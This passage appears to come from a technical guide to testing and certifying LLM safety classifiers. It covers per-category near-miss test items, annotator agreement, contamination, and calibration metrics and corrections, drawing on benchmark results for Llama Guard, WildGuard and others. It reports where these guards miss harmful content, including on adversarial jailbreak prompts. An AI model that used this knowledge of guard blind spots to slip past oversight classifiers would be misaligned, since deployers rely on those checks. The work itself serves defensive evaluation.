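Each category needs its own near-misses, because near-misses of one kind are a poor substitute for another. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested linear probes, simple classifiers that read signals inside a model. At a threshold set on harmless prompts that sound alarming, a probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the model itself refused 4% of them. If all of a test's near-misses concern weapons, the test won't reveal that a guard flags every message about grief.

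Each category also needs harmful items of its own, since a threshold for self-harm can't be chosen from examples of fraud. But harmful items alone are dangerous to tune on, as a study of small guards from August 2026 illustrates. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts, then trained much smaller classifiers to reproduce its verdicts, a method called distillation. They tested the results on 6,361 separate items in four parts:

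| Part | Items | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 1,585 | Harmful only |
| Headline | 1,176 | Harmful only, from a public benchmark |
| Stress | 3,000 | Harmful only, with adversarial wording |
| Benign | 600 | Harmless only, many resembling violations |

The development part would normally be used to choose thresholds, but it has no harmless items, so lowering a threshold there could only increase the number of harmful prompts caught. A threshold of zero would have blocked all 1,585 items with no measured false alarms, but in a product it would have blocked every prompt, harmless ones included. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues noticed this and left every threshold at 0.5.

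The study set aside 600 benign prompts before training. On those prompts, the false-alarm rate was 4.8% for the larger version of Llama Guard 3, 3.8% for the best small model, and 25.2% for a simple baseline that counts words and fragments of words. Testing on only the three harmful parts would have given all of them a false-alarm rate of zero. But the study reports only one rate per model across all 600 prompts, so a deployer can't tell whether the errors fall mainly on, say, people asking about medication. A certificate would need benign items for each category in both the tuning set and the certification set.

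Tests without benign items are common. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared 35 guards on 19 groups of benchmarks, seven of which had no benign items. Its own Russian tests match harmful prompts with benign ones from the same field, such as drugs with pharmacology, or fascism with the history of fascism. A guard that reacts only to the topic will misclassify one of the two prompts in such a pair.

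Even a carefully built benign set may not represent other benign sets. One guard flagged 4.3% of the benign responses in a set used during development, but 56.3% of the 71 benign responses in a set reserved until the model was final. The second set is small, but chance alone can't explain a gap that large.

### How much performance varies

*GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also called Poly-Guard, is the largest guard benchmark built from written policies. Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media, and used GPT-4o to help extract over 400 risk categories and 1,000 specific rules. They then had language models with weak safety training write content that broke each rule, and had a model make each unsafe example safe with as few edits as possible. They tested 19 guards on the resulting set of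 more than 100,000 items.

The share of unsafe items that a guard caught depended heavily on the domain:

| Guard | Cybersecurity | Finance | Education | Code generation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 90.0% | 86.0% | 84.4% | 54.6% | 79.3% |
| WildGuard | 86.2% | 77.1% | 65.2% | 50.3% | 72.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 69.8% | 49.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 38.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.9% | 60.6% | 23.1% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

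Llama Guard 4 caught three quarters of the cybersecurity violations but almost none of those based on the EU AI Act. As with profanity, mismatched policies explain part of the gap, because many of the Act's prohibitions, such as those on subliminal manipulation, do not clearly fit any of Llama Guard's categories.

Scores also differed between categories within a domain. On rules from Instagram, the guards averaged an F1 of 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for identity misrepresentation. Newer versions of a guard scored higher on average, but not in every category. Average F1 over 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.29 for the first Llama Guard to 0.61 for the fourth, but on hate speech the fourth version scored 0.73, lower than the third version's 0.78.

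A generated item in GuardSet-X gets its label from the instruction that produced it. If a model told to break a rule writes something harmless, the item still counts as unsafe, and a version minimally edited to be safe counts as safe even if it is still harmful. The gaps between domains are probably too big to be caused by these labelling errors, but small differences between guards could be.

The May 2026 comparison by Harsh and colleagues also found large differences in recall between categories. Averaged over 14 guards, recall was 78% for suicide and self-harm, 71% for violence, 51% for profanity and 43% for threats. No guard was best in every category. EthicalEye, a small classifier, caught 92% of profanity, more than any other guard, but only 19% of violence.

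Some of these differences may come from the sources of the items. All 173 self-harm items came from BeaverTails, a dataset labelled by people, while most of the threats came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text with automatic toxicity scores. Qwen Guard caught 95% of the unsafe BeaverTails items and 80% of the unsafe RealToxicityPrompts items, so threats may look harder than self-harm partly because they came from the harder dataset. The effect of a source can also differ between guards. Qwen Guard caught all 103 items from HarmBench but only 84 of the 154 from StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, while the next four guards in the ranking caught all 154. A tester can separate the effects of category and source by taking each category's items from at least two sources and reporting the miss rate for each source.

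The comparison can't give a false-alarm rate for each category because all its benign items came from RealToxicityPrompts. It is also unclear how many test items most categories have, because the published category counts add up to 78,380 but only 43,393 items are unsafe.

### Who decides what is harmful

Labels are judgements under a policy, so the policy has to be specific enough for two people working independently to apply it the same way. For each category, it should include a definition, borderline examples that fall just inside and just outside the category, and a rule for items that fit two categories.

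A vaguely defined category can make a guard model look weak. da Cruz Filho and colleagues used a harmful-advice category that covered specialised medical, legal and financial advice as well as other harm presented as advice. Llama Guard 3 and the small models all had F1 scores between 0.29 and 0.42 on it. Models tended to label the items safe or assign them to the category for the crime that the advice concerned. The researchers attributed the low scores to the definition and recommended narrowing it. A trial round with annotators before the main labelling would probably have revealed the problem with less effort.

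At least two people should label each item independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 items, each marks 50 as harmful, and they agree on 960. Raw agreement is 96%, but chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.58. The annotators agree on just 30 harmful items, and each marked 20 that the other labelled benign. If each had marked half the items as harmful, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.92. A certificate should therefore report both kappa and the share of harmful items for each category.

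Annotators often agree only moderately on which content is harmful. Oblakov and colleagues collected published figures for other projects, including a multi-annotator kappa of 0.55 to 0.72 for WildGuard's data and about 74% raw agreement for NVIDIA's Aegis. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for 145 newly written prompts, but only ten of those were benign and many were deliberate attacks, which may be easier to agree on than ordinary traffic.

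When annotators disagree, an expert in the policy should decide, and the tester should keep the original votes. Some items will remain uncertain because the policy doesn't settle them. The tester can show how much these gaps in the policy affect the error rates by reporting the rates twice, once with the uncertain items counted as harmful and once as benign.

Language models now do much of the labelling. At Pinterest, a model given the written policy labels over a million items a day, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Before Pinterest uses the model for a new policy, its labels must come close enough to the majority vote of three human reviewers. People then check a random part of each day's sample, in case the model or the content changes. *Protect* (2025) describes using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to relabel publicly available safety datasets after finding that many of their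 labels came from keywords. People checked samples of the changes.

A certificate can overstate a guard's accuracy if the model that labels the test items makes the same mistakes as the guard. If both classify a veiled threat as harmless, the item is labelled benign and the guard is scored as correct for passing it. For this reason, da Cruz Filho and colleagues did not use Llama Guard 3 to label their test items, since their scores would then have measured agreement with Llama Guard 3. A tester can use a language model for a first round of labelling, but it should come from a different family than the guard, and people should check a random sample of its labels in every category.

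Labelling items by automatic score also requires choosing a threshold. Harsh and colleagues counted a RealToxicityPrompts item as unsafe if its toxicity score was above 0.5, then repeated the analysis with other values. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the unsafe share of the whole test from 90.6% to 24.4% and raised Qwen Guard's recall from 71% to 92%, although the guard's outputs were identical. The ranking of the leading guards hardly changed, but a certificate states error rates, which depend on the threshold.

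### What label errors do to the error rates

If 3% of the items labelled harmful are in fact benign, a perfect guard will pass them and appear to miss 3%. More generally,

apparent miss rate = (1 − e)m + e(1 − f)

where e is the share of harmful labels that are wrong, m is the guard's true miss rate, and f is the share of the mislabelled items that it flags. With e at 3%:

| Guard | True miss rate | Flags among mislabelled items | Apparent miss rate |
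|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Good | 2% | 0% | 4.9% |
| Good but jumpy | 2% | 50% | 3.4% |
| Trained on the same label errors | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

Measured against these labels, the last guard looks three times better than the perfect one, even though it makes more mistakes. When label errors are this common, differences of a point or two between guards mean little. Adding items doesn't help, because their labels would contain errors too.

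Harmful items mislabelled as benign inflate the false-alarm rate. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls among the items labelled benign. The detector correctly flagged the request, but the test counted this as a false alarm.

When harm is rare, many of the harmful labels can be wrong even if the labellers are careful. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content violates a policy, a labeller who wrongly marks 0.1% of the benign content will produce about as many false violations as true ones. In the low-risk group of the earlier sampling example, where each message has a weight of 190, wrongly labelling 1% of the benign messages as harmful would add about 50 messages to the five that are harmful. The estimated miss rate would then mostly reflect labelling errors.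 Experts should review every harmful label in such a group and a random sample of the benign labels.

A fair check of the labels uses a random sample of all the items, and the reviewers don't see the guard's verdicts. *GLiGuard* (2026) rechecked only its guard's false alarms, judged a notable portion of the benchmark's labels debatable, and concluded that the true false-alarm rate was lower than the measured one. That may well be right, but a review of false alarms alone can only lower the rate. The items labelled benign that the guard passed could include harmful ones, and correcting those labels would raise the miss rate.

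Choosing items because models fail on them also concentrates label errors, since a wrong label makes a correct answer look like a failure. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied this in image benchmarks. It cites a hard image set whose makers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and still estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. Guard testers who collect "hard cases" this way should expect the same problem and add extra review.

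### Contamination and near-duplicates

A test is contaminated if its items were in the guard's training data. The guard may then recognise items that it couldn't otherwise have judged correctly. Oblakov and colleagues audited their own guard and found that 21.3% of the 1,964 prompts in the Aegis-2.0 test set overlapped its training data, with 176 substantial word-for-word matches. They had already screened the training data against that test set, but their rules varied from one stage to another. The guard had also caught 99.9% of a Russian set of prompt injections (text that tries to override a system's instructions), but 27.1% of that set overlapped the training data.

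Testers can look for overlap in several ways:

- **Exact matching** compares a hash of each text after removing differences in spacing and capitals. It misses any item with a changed word.
- **MinHash** estimates how many short sequences two texts have in common, so it finds lightly edited copies.
- **Embedding search** turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the closest training item. *StepGuard* (2026) used it on tests for a guard that checks AI agents, and found that at least 99.7% of the test instructions had no training instruction with a similarity of 0.90 or more.

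da Cruz Filho and colleagues used exact matching, with MinHash as an optional second step, and deleted the training copy whenever a prompt appeared in both places. An outside tester usually can't change the training data, so the test item has to go. None of these methods is complete. The English version of the Russian injection set showed little overlap, but it was a translation of the same 4,417 items, and a search within one language doesn't find translations.

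Strict matching can also delete useful items. A near-miss that differs from a harmful prompt by three words looks like a duplicate of it, and Oblakov and colleagues relaxed their rule because it removed too many matched benign examples. The tester can keep both items and use the group number in the item record to put them in the same split, so that a threshold tuned on one isn't then certified on the other.

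Duplicates make a test set's support look larger than it is. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of the items in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, were nearly identical to others. Two hundred self-harm items made by rewording 40 prompts provide much less evidence than 200 separate ones, because a guard that misses one wording will often miss the other four. A certificate should give the number of distinct groups of similar items as well as the total number of items.

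Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial guards. Young found that all ten guards in one comparison were less accurate on newly written prompts than on public ones, which could reflect contamination, harder prompts or both. The best protection against contamination is to use items created after the developer finished training. A sample of recent traffic meets that condition, as long as the deployer hasn't sent the same messages to the developer.

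### Material that testers may not hold

Ofcom notes that much child sexual abuse material is unlawful to hold unless specific legal defences apply, so the usual dataset suppliers may not be able to provide it for testing. Ofcom may instead seek the material from law enforcement agencies under special agreements. Even a regulator might not find several independent collections, which would make it hard to keep test images separate from those developers had used. One remedy Ofcom suggests is extra testing on material collected after a developer has submitted its technology.

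A private tester without such an agreement should report the miss rate for that material as "not tested". Substituting legal adult content would measure a different ability, and a deployer could wrongly take the result as evidence that the guard detects abuse images. The tester can still measure false alarms on similar but lawful material, such as legal pornography, which is Ofcom's example for this category. To measure the miss rate, the tester could have the guard run by a body that may lawfully hold the material, and receive only the counts. Text in this category may also be illegal in some countries, so testers need legal advice before they collect or generate any.

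## Measuring calibration category by category

Once each category has its own labelled items, a tester can compute the guard's error rates and check whether its scores work as probabilities. A guard is calibrated if 90% of the items it scores at 0.90 are harmful, 60% of those it scores at 0.60 are harmful, and so on for every score. Deployers depend on this when they use the score itself, for example by sending everything between 0.40 and 0.80 to human reviewers. The miss rate and false-alarm rate can't reveal a calibration problem. If a developer halved every score and the threshold, both rates would stay the same, but items that had scored 0.90 would now score 0.45.

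Measuring calibration requires labelled items. Koomullil (2026) conjectures in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* that no system can prove its own confidence scores are calibrated without external labelled data.

Calibration has to be measured separately for each category because errors in opposite directions cancel when categories are pooled. Suppose that among items scored at 0.80, 95% are harmful in the self-harm category and 65% in the fraud category. If both categories have the same number of items at that score, the pooled share is 80%, so the score looks perfectly calibrated even though it is off by 15 points in each category. The measures below are established, but the main calibration studies of guard models report results by dataset. Reporting them by harm category, using each category's harmful items and its own benign items, is a proposal.

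### From scores to a calibration error

Most papers measure the calibration of a guard's confidence in its verdict. With two verdicts and the usual threshold of one half, confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm, so it runs from 0.5 to 1. The tester sorts items into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the guard is calibrated and below it if the guard is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many items each bin holds, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, so a certificate should include the counts beside it.

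Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the total. Take a category with 200 items in two bins:

| Items | Mean confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.95 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 80 | 0.70 | 65% | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

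The ECE is 0.11. The guard is overconfident in both bins, but the formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so an underconfident guard could get the same figure.

Calculating ECE from a guard's confidence in its verdicts can also hide errors that depend on the verdict. Suppose a guard gives 100 "safe" verdicts and 100 "unsafe" verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.90. All of the "safe" verdicts are correct, as are 80 of the "unsafe" ones. Overall accuracy is 90%, which matches the confidence, so the ECE is zero. Binning by the probability of harm separates the two groups. The predicted rate of harm is 10% in the first group and 90% in the second, but the actual rates are 0% and 80%, so the ECE is 0.10. A certificate should bin by the probability of harm because deployers read the score that way.

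Class-conditional ECE applies the confidence formula separately to harmful and benign items. It shows whether the guard's confident errors fall on harmful or benign items, but even a perfectly calibrated guard doesn't score zero on it. If such a guard gives 100 items a score of 0.70, 70 of them are harmful, and a threshold of 0.50 flags all 100. Accuracy is 100% on the harmful items and 0% on the benign ones, so the class-conditional gaps are 0.30 and 0.70, while the ordinary ECE is zero.

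Two other measures need no bins. With y equal to 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

negative log-likelihood (NLL) = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A benign item scored at 0.90 adds 0.81 to the Brier sum and 2.3 to the NLL sum. At 0.999 it adds about 1.0 and 6.9, so NLL penalizes extreme confidence far more. Both measures also depend on how well the scores separate harmful items from benign ones. This makes them useful alongside ECE, because a guard that gave every item 0.50 on a balanced test would have a perfect ECE but be useless. Its Brier score would be 0.25. In the 200-item category, if every item had its bin's average confidence, the Brier score would be about 0.20. Correcting both confidences would lower it only to 0.19, because most of that guard's error comes from wrong verdicts, which recalibration cannot fix.

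### Why small categories look miscalibrated

ECE is biased upward when there are few items. Even if a guard is perfectly calibrated, each bin's accuracy differs from its confidence by chance, and the formula counts every difference as error. The average gap due to chance in a bin of n items with true accuracy a is about 0.8 × √(a(1 − a)/n). A calibrated guard that is right 80% of the time in each of ten bins would therefore have an ECE of about 0.07 on 200 items and about 0.02 on 2,000. With five bins, its ECE on 200 items would be about 0.05.

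In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated an image classifier that was perfectly calibrated by construction. On samples of 200 items, the usual method, which uses 15 equal-width bins, still consistently reported large calibration errors. In a separate simulation, they found that with fewer than 500 items, they could reliably detect miscalibration only if it exceeded 10%, and that detecting 2% took more than 10,000 items. Many harm categories have far fewer than 10,000 items, so a certificate could reasonably omit ECE for categories below some minimum size.

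Using fewer bins reduces the bias but can hide real errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Guards often give scores close to 0 or 1, so equal-width bins put most items at the ends and leave the middle bins nearly empty. On all three image datasets they studied, Roelofs and colleagues got less biased results from bins with equal numbers of items. They also proposed choosing the number of bins by adding more as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

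Another remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) simulates each bin's accuracy many times from a normal distribution centered on the observed value, then estimates the bias as the average simulated gap minus the observed gap. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the simulation with a faster integral. In the 200-item category, the correction is about 0.01 for the smaller bin and almost nothing for the larger, so the ECE falls only from 0.11 to 0.106, which means chance explains very little of that guard's calibration error. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a corrected ECE can be slightly negative, but still recommends it for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests using the uncorrected ECE reject well-calibrated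 models too often.

Beside each category's ECE, a certificate should therefore report:

- the binning method, with the count and signed gap for each bin;
- the bias-corrected ECE;
- the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated guard with the same scores would get, which a tester can find by repeatedly drawing random labels from those scores;
- a confidence interval;
- the Brier score and NLL.

A common way to get the interval is the bootstrap, which recomputes the ECE on many random resamples of the test items. The interval shows how much the ECE varies with the choice of items, but it doesn't remove the upward bias.

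Labeling errors also make a well-calibrated guard look miscalibrated. If 3% of harmful items are labeled safe and 3% of safe items are labeled harmful, items that a perfectly calibrated guard scores at 0.99 will be labeled harmful only 96% of the time.

### Reading a probability from generated text

An LLM computes a number called a logit for every word, or piece of a word, that it could write next. To get a probability from a guard that answers in words, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits z of the two label words and ignore the rest:

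p = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a 63% chance of coming next, "safe" 7%, and all other words 30%. Then p is 0.63/0.70, or 0.90. The tester should also record the total probability of the other words, because a high value suggests the wrong prompt template or label words.

The probability a guard assigns to the word "unsafe" is its probability that the item is harmful in any way. Many guards then write a category code, and the tester can read its probability in the same way. If the guard assigns 0.90 to "unsafe" and then 0.80 to the self-harm code, the probability of self-harm is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. A certificate has to state whether it covers the probability of any harm or that of a specific category.

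For a guard that reasons before answering, the tester reads the label's probability after the reasoning. By then the reasoning has often determined the answer, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were zero or one.

A general-purpose model can also state its confidence in words. Hu asked six models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and compared each rating with the probability the model gave its answer. The ratings were better calibrated for every model. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE was 0.19 with ratings and 0.37 with probabilities. But the ratings were worse at identifying wrong answers, perhaps because ten values can't separate items finely.

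Liu and colleagues excluded hosted moderation services whose scores are not probabilities. A tester can still include such a service by using the tuning set to fit a curve that converts each score into the share of items at that score that are harmful. The tester then measures the calibration of the converted scores on the certification set, and the certificate covers the service and the curve together.

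If an interface returns only a label, as the Llama Guard wrapper does, the calibration entry should read "not available". Hu left it blank for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, whose interface hides the probabilities. The tester can still certify the two error rates and report what share of the items given each label are harmful. For a guard with three labels, those shares might be 95% for "unsafe", 60% for "controversial" and 8% for "safe". This gives a coarse but usable scale for a test set with the same mix of items. Running the guard several times with random sampling and counting the votes would give a finer scale, but it takes more computation and no longer tests the deployed settings. When Hu tried this with five runs per item, agreement between runs was the weakest of the three signals for identifying errors.

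### Confidence and error direction in Safety-Flag

Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, measures error rates, calibration, and whether low confidence identifies wrong verdicts, all on the same items. The balanced test set draws on BeaverTails, XSTest, Ethics, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiChat and ToxiGen. Hu converted the original labels to "flag" or "do not flag" by fixed rules. As a check, two language models relabelled 150 items from six of the datasets and agreed closely with the converted labels (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87). Agreement was weaker on Aegis (0.68 and 0.61).

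The benchmark covers six general-purpose models, four dedicated guards and three reference models. The general-purpose models chose between option A, which flags the item, and option B, which doesn't. Their confidence is the probability of the chosen letter.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | ECE, harmful items | ECE, benign items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 |
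| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. The class-conditional figures follow the same pattern. Llama's ECE was 0.030 on harmful items, where "flag" is the right answer, and 0.730 on benign ones, where it was usually wrong and very confident. A test with only harmful items would have made it look almost perfectly calibrated. All six models tested are open models from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current general-purpose models, but the same measurements can be made on any guard that gives a probability.

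OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B have nearly the same ECE, although OLMo misses six times as much harmful content. OLMo's confidence is also less useful for choosing which items people should review. When Hu set aside the half of the items with the lowest confidence, the error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo.

OLMo's pooled ECE also hides large differences between datasets. Its ECE was 0.039 on Aegis and 0.446 on BeaverTails, and with about 200 items in each, chance can't account for the second number. Each dataset contains several kinds of harm, so these figures don't show calibration by category, but a pooled ECE could hide differences between categories in the same way.

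Some of the measured confidence may reflect a bias toward one answer letter. Hu swapped the letters for four models on three datasets, and in four of the 12 cases the model's errors switched from mostly false alarms to mostly misses, or the reverse. On Ethics, OLMo flagged 3% of benign items and missed 80% of harmful ones before the swap. Afterward, it flagged 73% of benign items and missed 2% of harmful ones. Calibration figures therefore depend on the exact prompt, as error rates do.

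Hu ran the four guards on six of the seven datasets, using the guards' own label words instead of letters. The seventh, Ethics, asks for moral judgements about everyday actions, which content-safety guards are not built to make.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 33% | 18% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 35% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard | 13% | 11% | 0.092 |
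| ShieldGemma (9B) | 4% | 50% | 0.178 |
| Aegis | 19% | 17% | 0.076 |

The guards were better calibrated and raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, though two of them missed much more harmful content. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps the datasets named after them, which may inflate their scores. Without the results affected by this overlap, the guards' average ECE was 0.13.

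### Guards from 2024 to 2026

Liu and colleagues published the first broad study of guard calibration in 2024. They tested nine guards on public datasets of prompts and responses. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge). Several guards, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%.

Calibration was worse on jailbreak attempts. On a set of adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%, so its probabilities were badly off even though its verdicts were mostly right. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on answers from Qwen and 39.4% on answers from Zephyr. Those groups contained only 62 and 33 answers, sorted into 15 bins, so chance inflates both figures, though probably not enough to explain the whole difference.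 Two of the prompt datasets contained only harmful items, so their ECE measures calibration on harmful prompts alone. Llama Guard's ECE of 68% on one of them mostly reflects how many harmful prompts it missed.

A newer guard, LLaDA-Guard, gets its probability in a different way. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built it on a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. The guard hides some of the words in a message and measures how well the model restores them when told that the message is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. Its score s is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and its probability of harm is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Lek and colleagues compared it with 12 other guards on seven datasets. These are the averages for LLaDA-Guard and five of the others:

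| Guard | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

LLaDA-Guard had the best average on all three measures, but its ECE on OpenAI's moderation dataset was worse than Llama Guard 3's (0.16 against 0.07). It also needs more computation, because by default it scores three masked versions of each message under each label, while an ordinary guard typically needs a single pass.

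ECE should be reported alongside other metrics, as Llama Guard 4 shows. Its ECE is lower than Qwen3Guard's, but its NLL is three and a half times as high, which suggests that it makes some errors with near-total certainty. Lek and colleagues measure such errors directly, as the share of all items that a guard gets wrong with confidence above 90%. They plot this rate against ECE without listing the values, and the plot shows LLaDA-Guard low on both and Qwen3Guard substantially higher on both. A certificate should include this rate for each category, because it is easy to compute and a product that sends only low-confidence items to reviewers will never catch these errors. In the 200-item category, if every item in the first bin had a confidence above 90%, the bin's 24 wrong verdicts would give a rate of 12%.

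The two studies report different ECEs for some of the same guards. On ToxicChat, for example, Liu and colleagues report 14.5% for Llama Guard 3, while Lek and colleagues report 7.7%. Differences in the prompt template, label words, data release or binning could each contribute, so a published ECE alone is a poor substitute for one measured on the deployed configuration.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, T. For a guard with two labels, the corrected probability is

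p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln(p / (1 − p))

A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.50. With T at 2, for example, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75, and 0.50 does not change. A T below 1 moves scores towards 0 or 1. The tester chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on the tuning set, then measures ECE on the certification set. The tester applies this correction after the guard has run, so T is separate from the sampling temperature in the configuration record.

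Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. Verdicts at a threshold of one half don't change either. At any other threshold, the error rates stay the same only if the threshold moves too. After the correction above, a deployer who flagged items at 0.90 would need a new threshold of 0.75. Keeping 0.90 would be like raising the old threshold to about 0.99, and the guard would miss more.

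Hu fitted T for each general-purpose model on half of the items and tested it on the other half, over 20 random splits. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B improved from 0.198 to 0.035 with a T of 5.7. Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 0.118 with a T of 9.0, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. One likely reason is that dividing by T can't correct a constant bias towards "flag". Platt scaling corrects this bias by replacing z/T with az + b and fitting both a and b.

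A temperature fitted on one kind of content may not suit another. Liu and colleagues first fitted the temperature on XSTest and applied it to every benchmark. On WildGuard's prompts, this lowered Llama Guard's ECE only from 28.6% to 26.0%, while fitting on 100 items from WildGuard's own training data lowered it to 19.9%. The XSTest temperature raised MD-Judge's average ECE from 11.4% to 14.5%. Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels and adjusts for the guard's answer to an empty message. It helped most guards on prompts but raised the WildGuard model's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

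These results support fitting a separate correction for each category, but this is risky when a category has few tuning items. Suppose a category has 25 tuning items and the guard gets all of them right at a threshold of one half. The NLL keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero, so the fitted correction turns nearly every score into 0 or 1. Yet the 95% upper confidence limit on the guard's true error rate in that category is still 11%.

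Guo and colleagues saw overfitting on a larger scale. For an image classifier with 100 classes, fitting a single temperature cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, fitted about 10,000 parameters on 5,000 images and raised ECE to 25.5%. Using a separate temperature for each of a dozen categories requires far fewer parameters, but each is fitted on only one category's items.

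A sensible default is to fit one temperature for the whole guard and give a category its own only if that lowers NLL on held-out tuning items. A tester can also use a weighted average of the two temperatures, giving the category's own more weight the more items the category has. Either way, the certificate should list the corrections as part of the configuration and report the ECE before and after them.

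### Calibration at a different prevalence

A guard that is calibrated on a balanced test will be badly overconfident in traffic where harm is rare. For example, if 100 test items score 0.90, 90 of them are harmful and 10 are benign. At a prevalence of 1%, there are 99 benign messages for every harmful one, so the guard would give that score to 990 benign messages for every 90 harmful ones. Only about 8% of messages scored at 0.90 would then be harmful.

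The correction multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_test / (1 − π_test)]

Here π is the prevalence. On a balanced test the last term is 1. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9. At a prevalence of 0.01, the odds fall to 9 × (0.01/0.99) = 0.091, which is a probability of 0.083.

| Score on a balanced test | At 7% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.5% |
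|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

LLaDA-Guard's formula assumes that safe and unsafe messages are equally common, so its probabilities need this correction in most products. The same is true of a guard calibrated on Safety-Flag's balanced items. Temperature scaling on a balanced set can't replace the correction, because it moves scores towards or away from one half, while a change in prevalence shifts them all in the same direction. The tester should apply the temperature first and then the odds correction, neither of which changes the order of the scores.

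The odds correction assumes that only the mix of harmful and benign items changes between the test set and deployment, so the guard's scores within each class must have the same distribution in both. Near-miss benign items break this assumption because they get high scores more often than ordinary benign messages do. If they make up most of a category's benign test items, the corrected probability will usually be too low. A new jailbreak method breaks the assumption by lowering the scores of harmful messages. The deployer also has to know the prevalence of each category. When harm is rare, an estimate that is twice the true prevalence roughly doubles the corrected probability.

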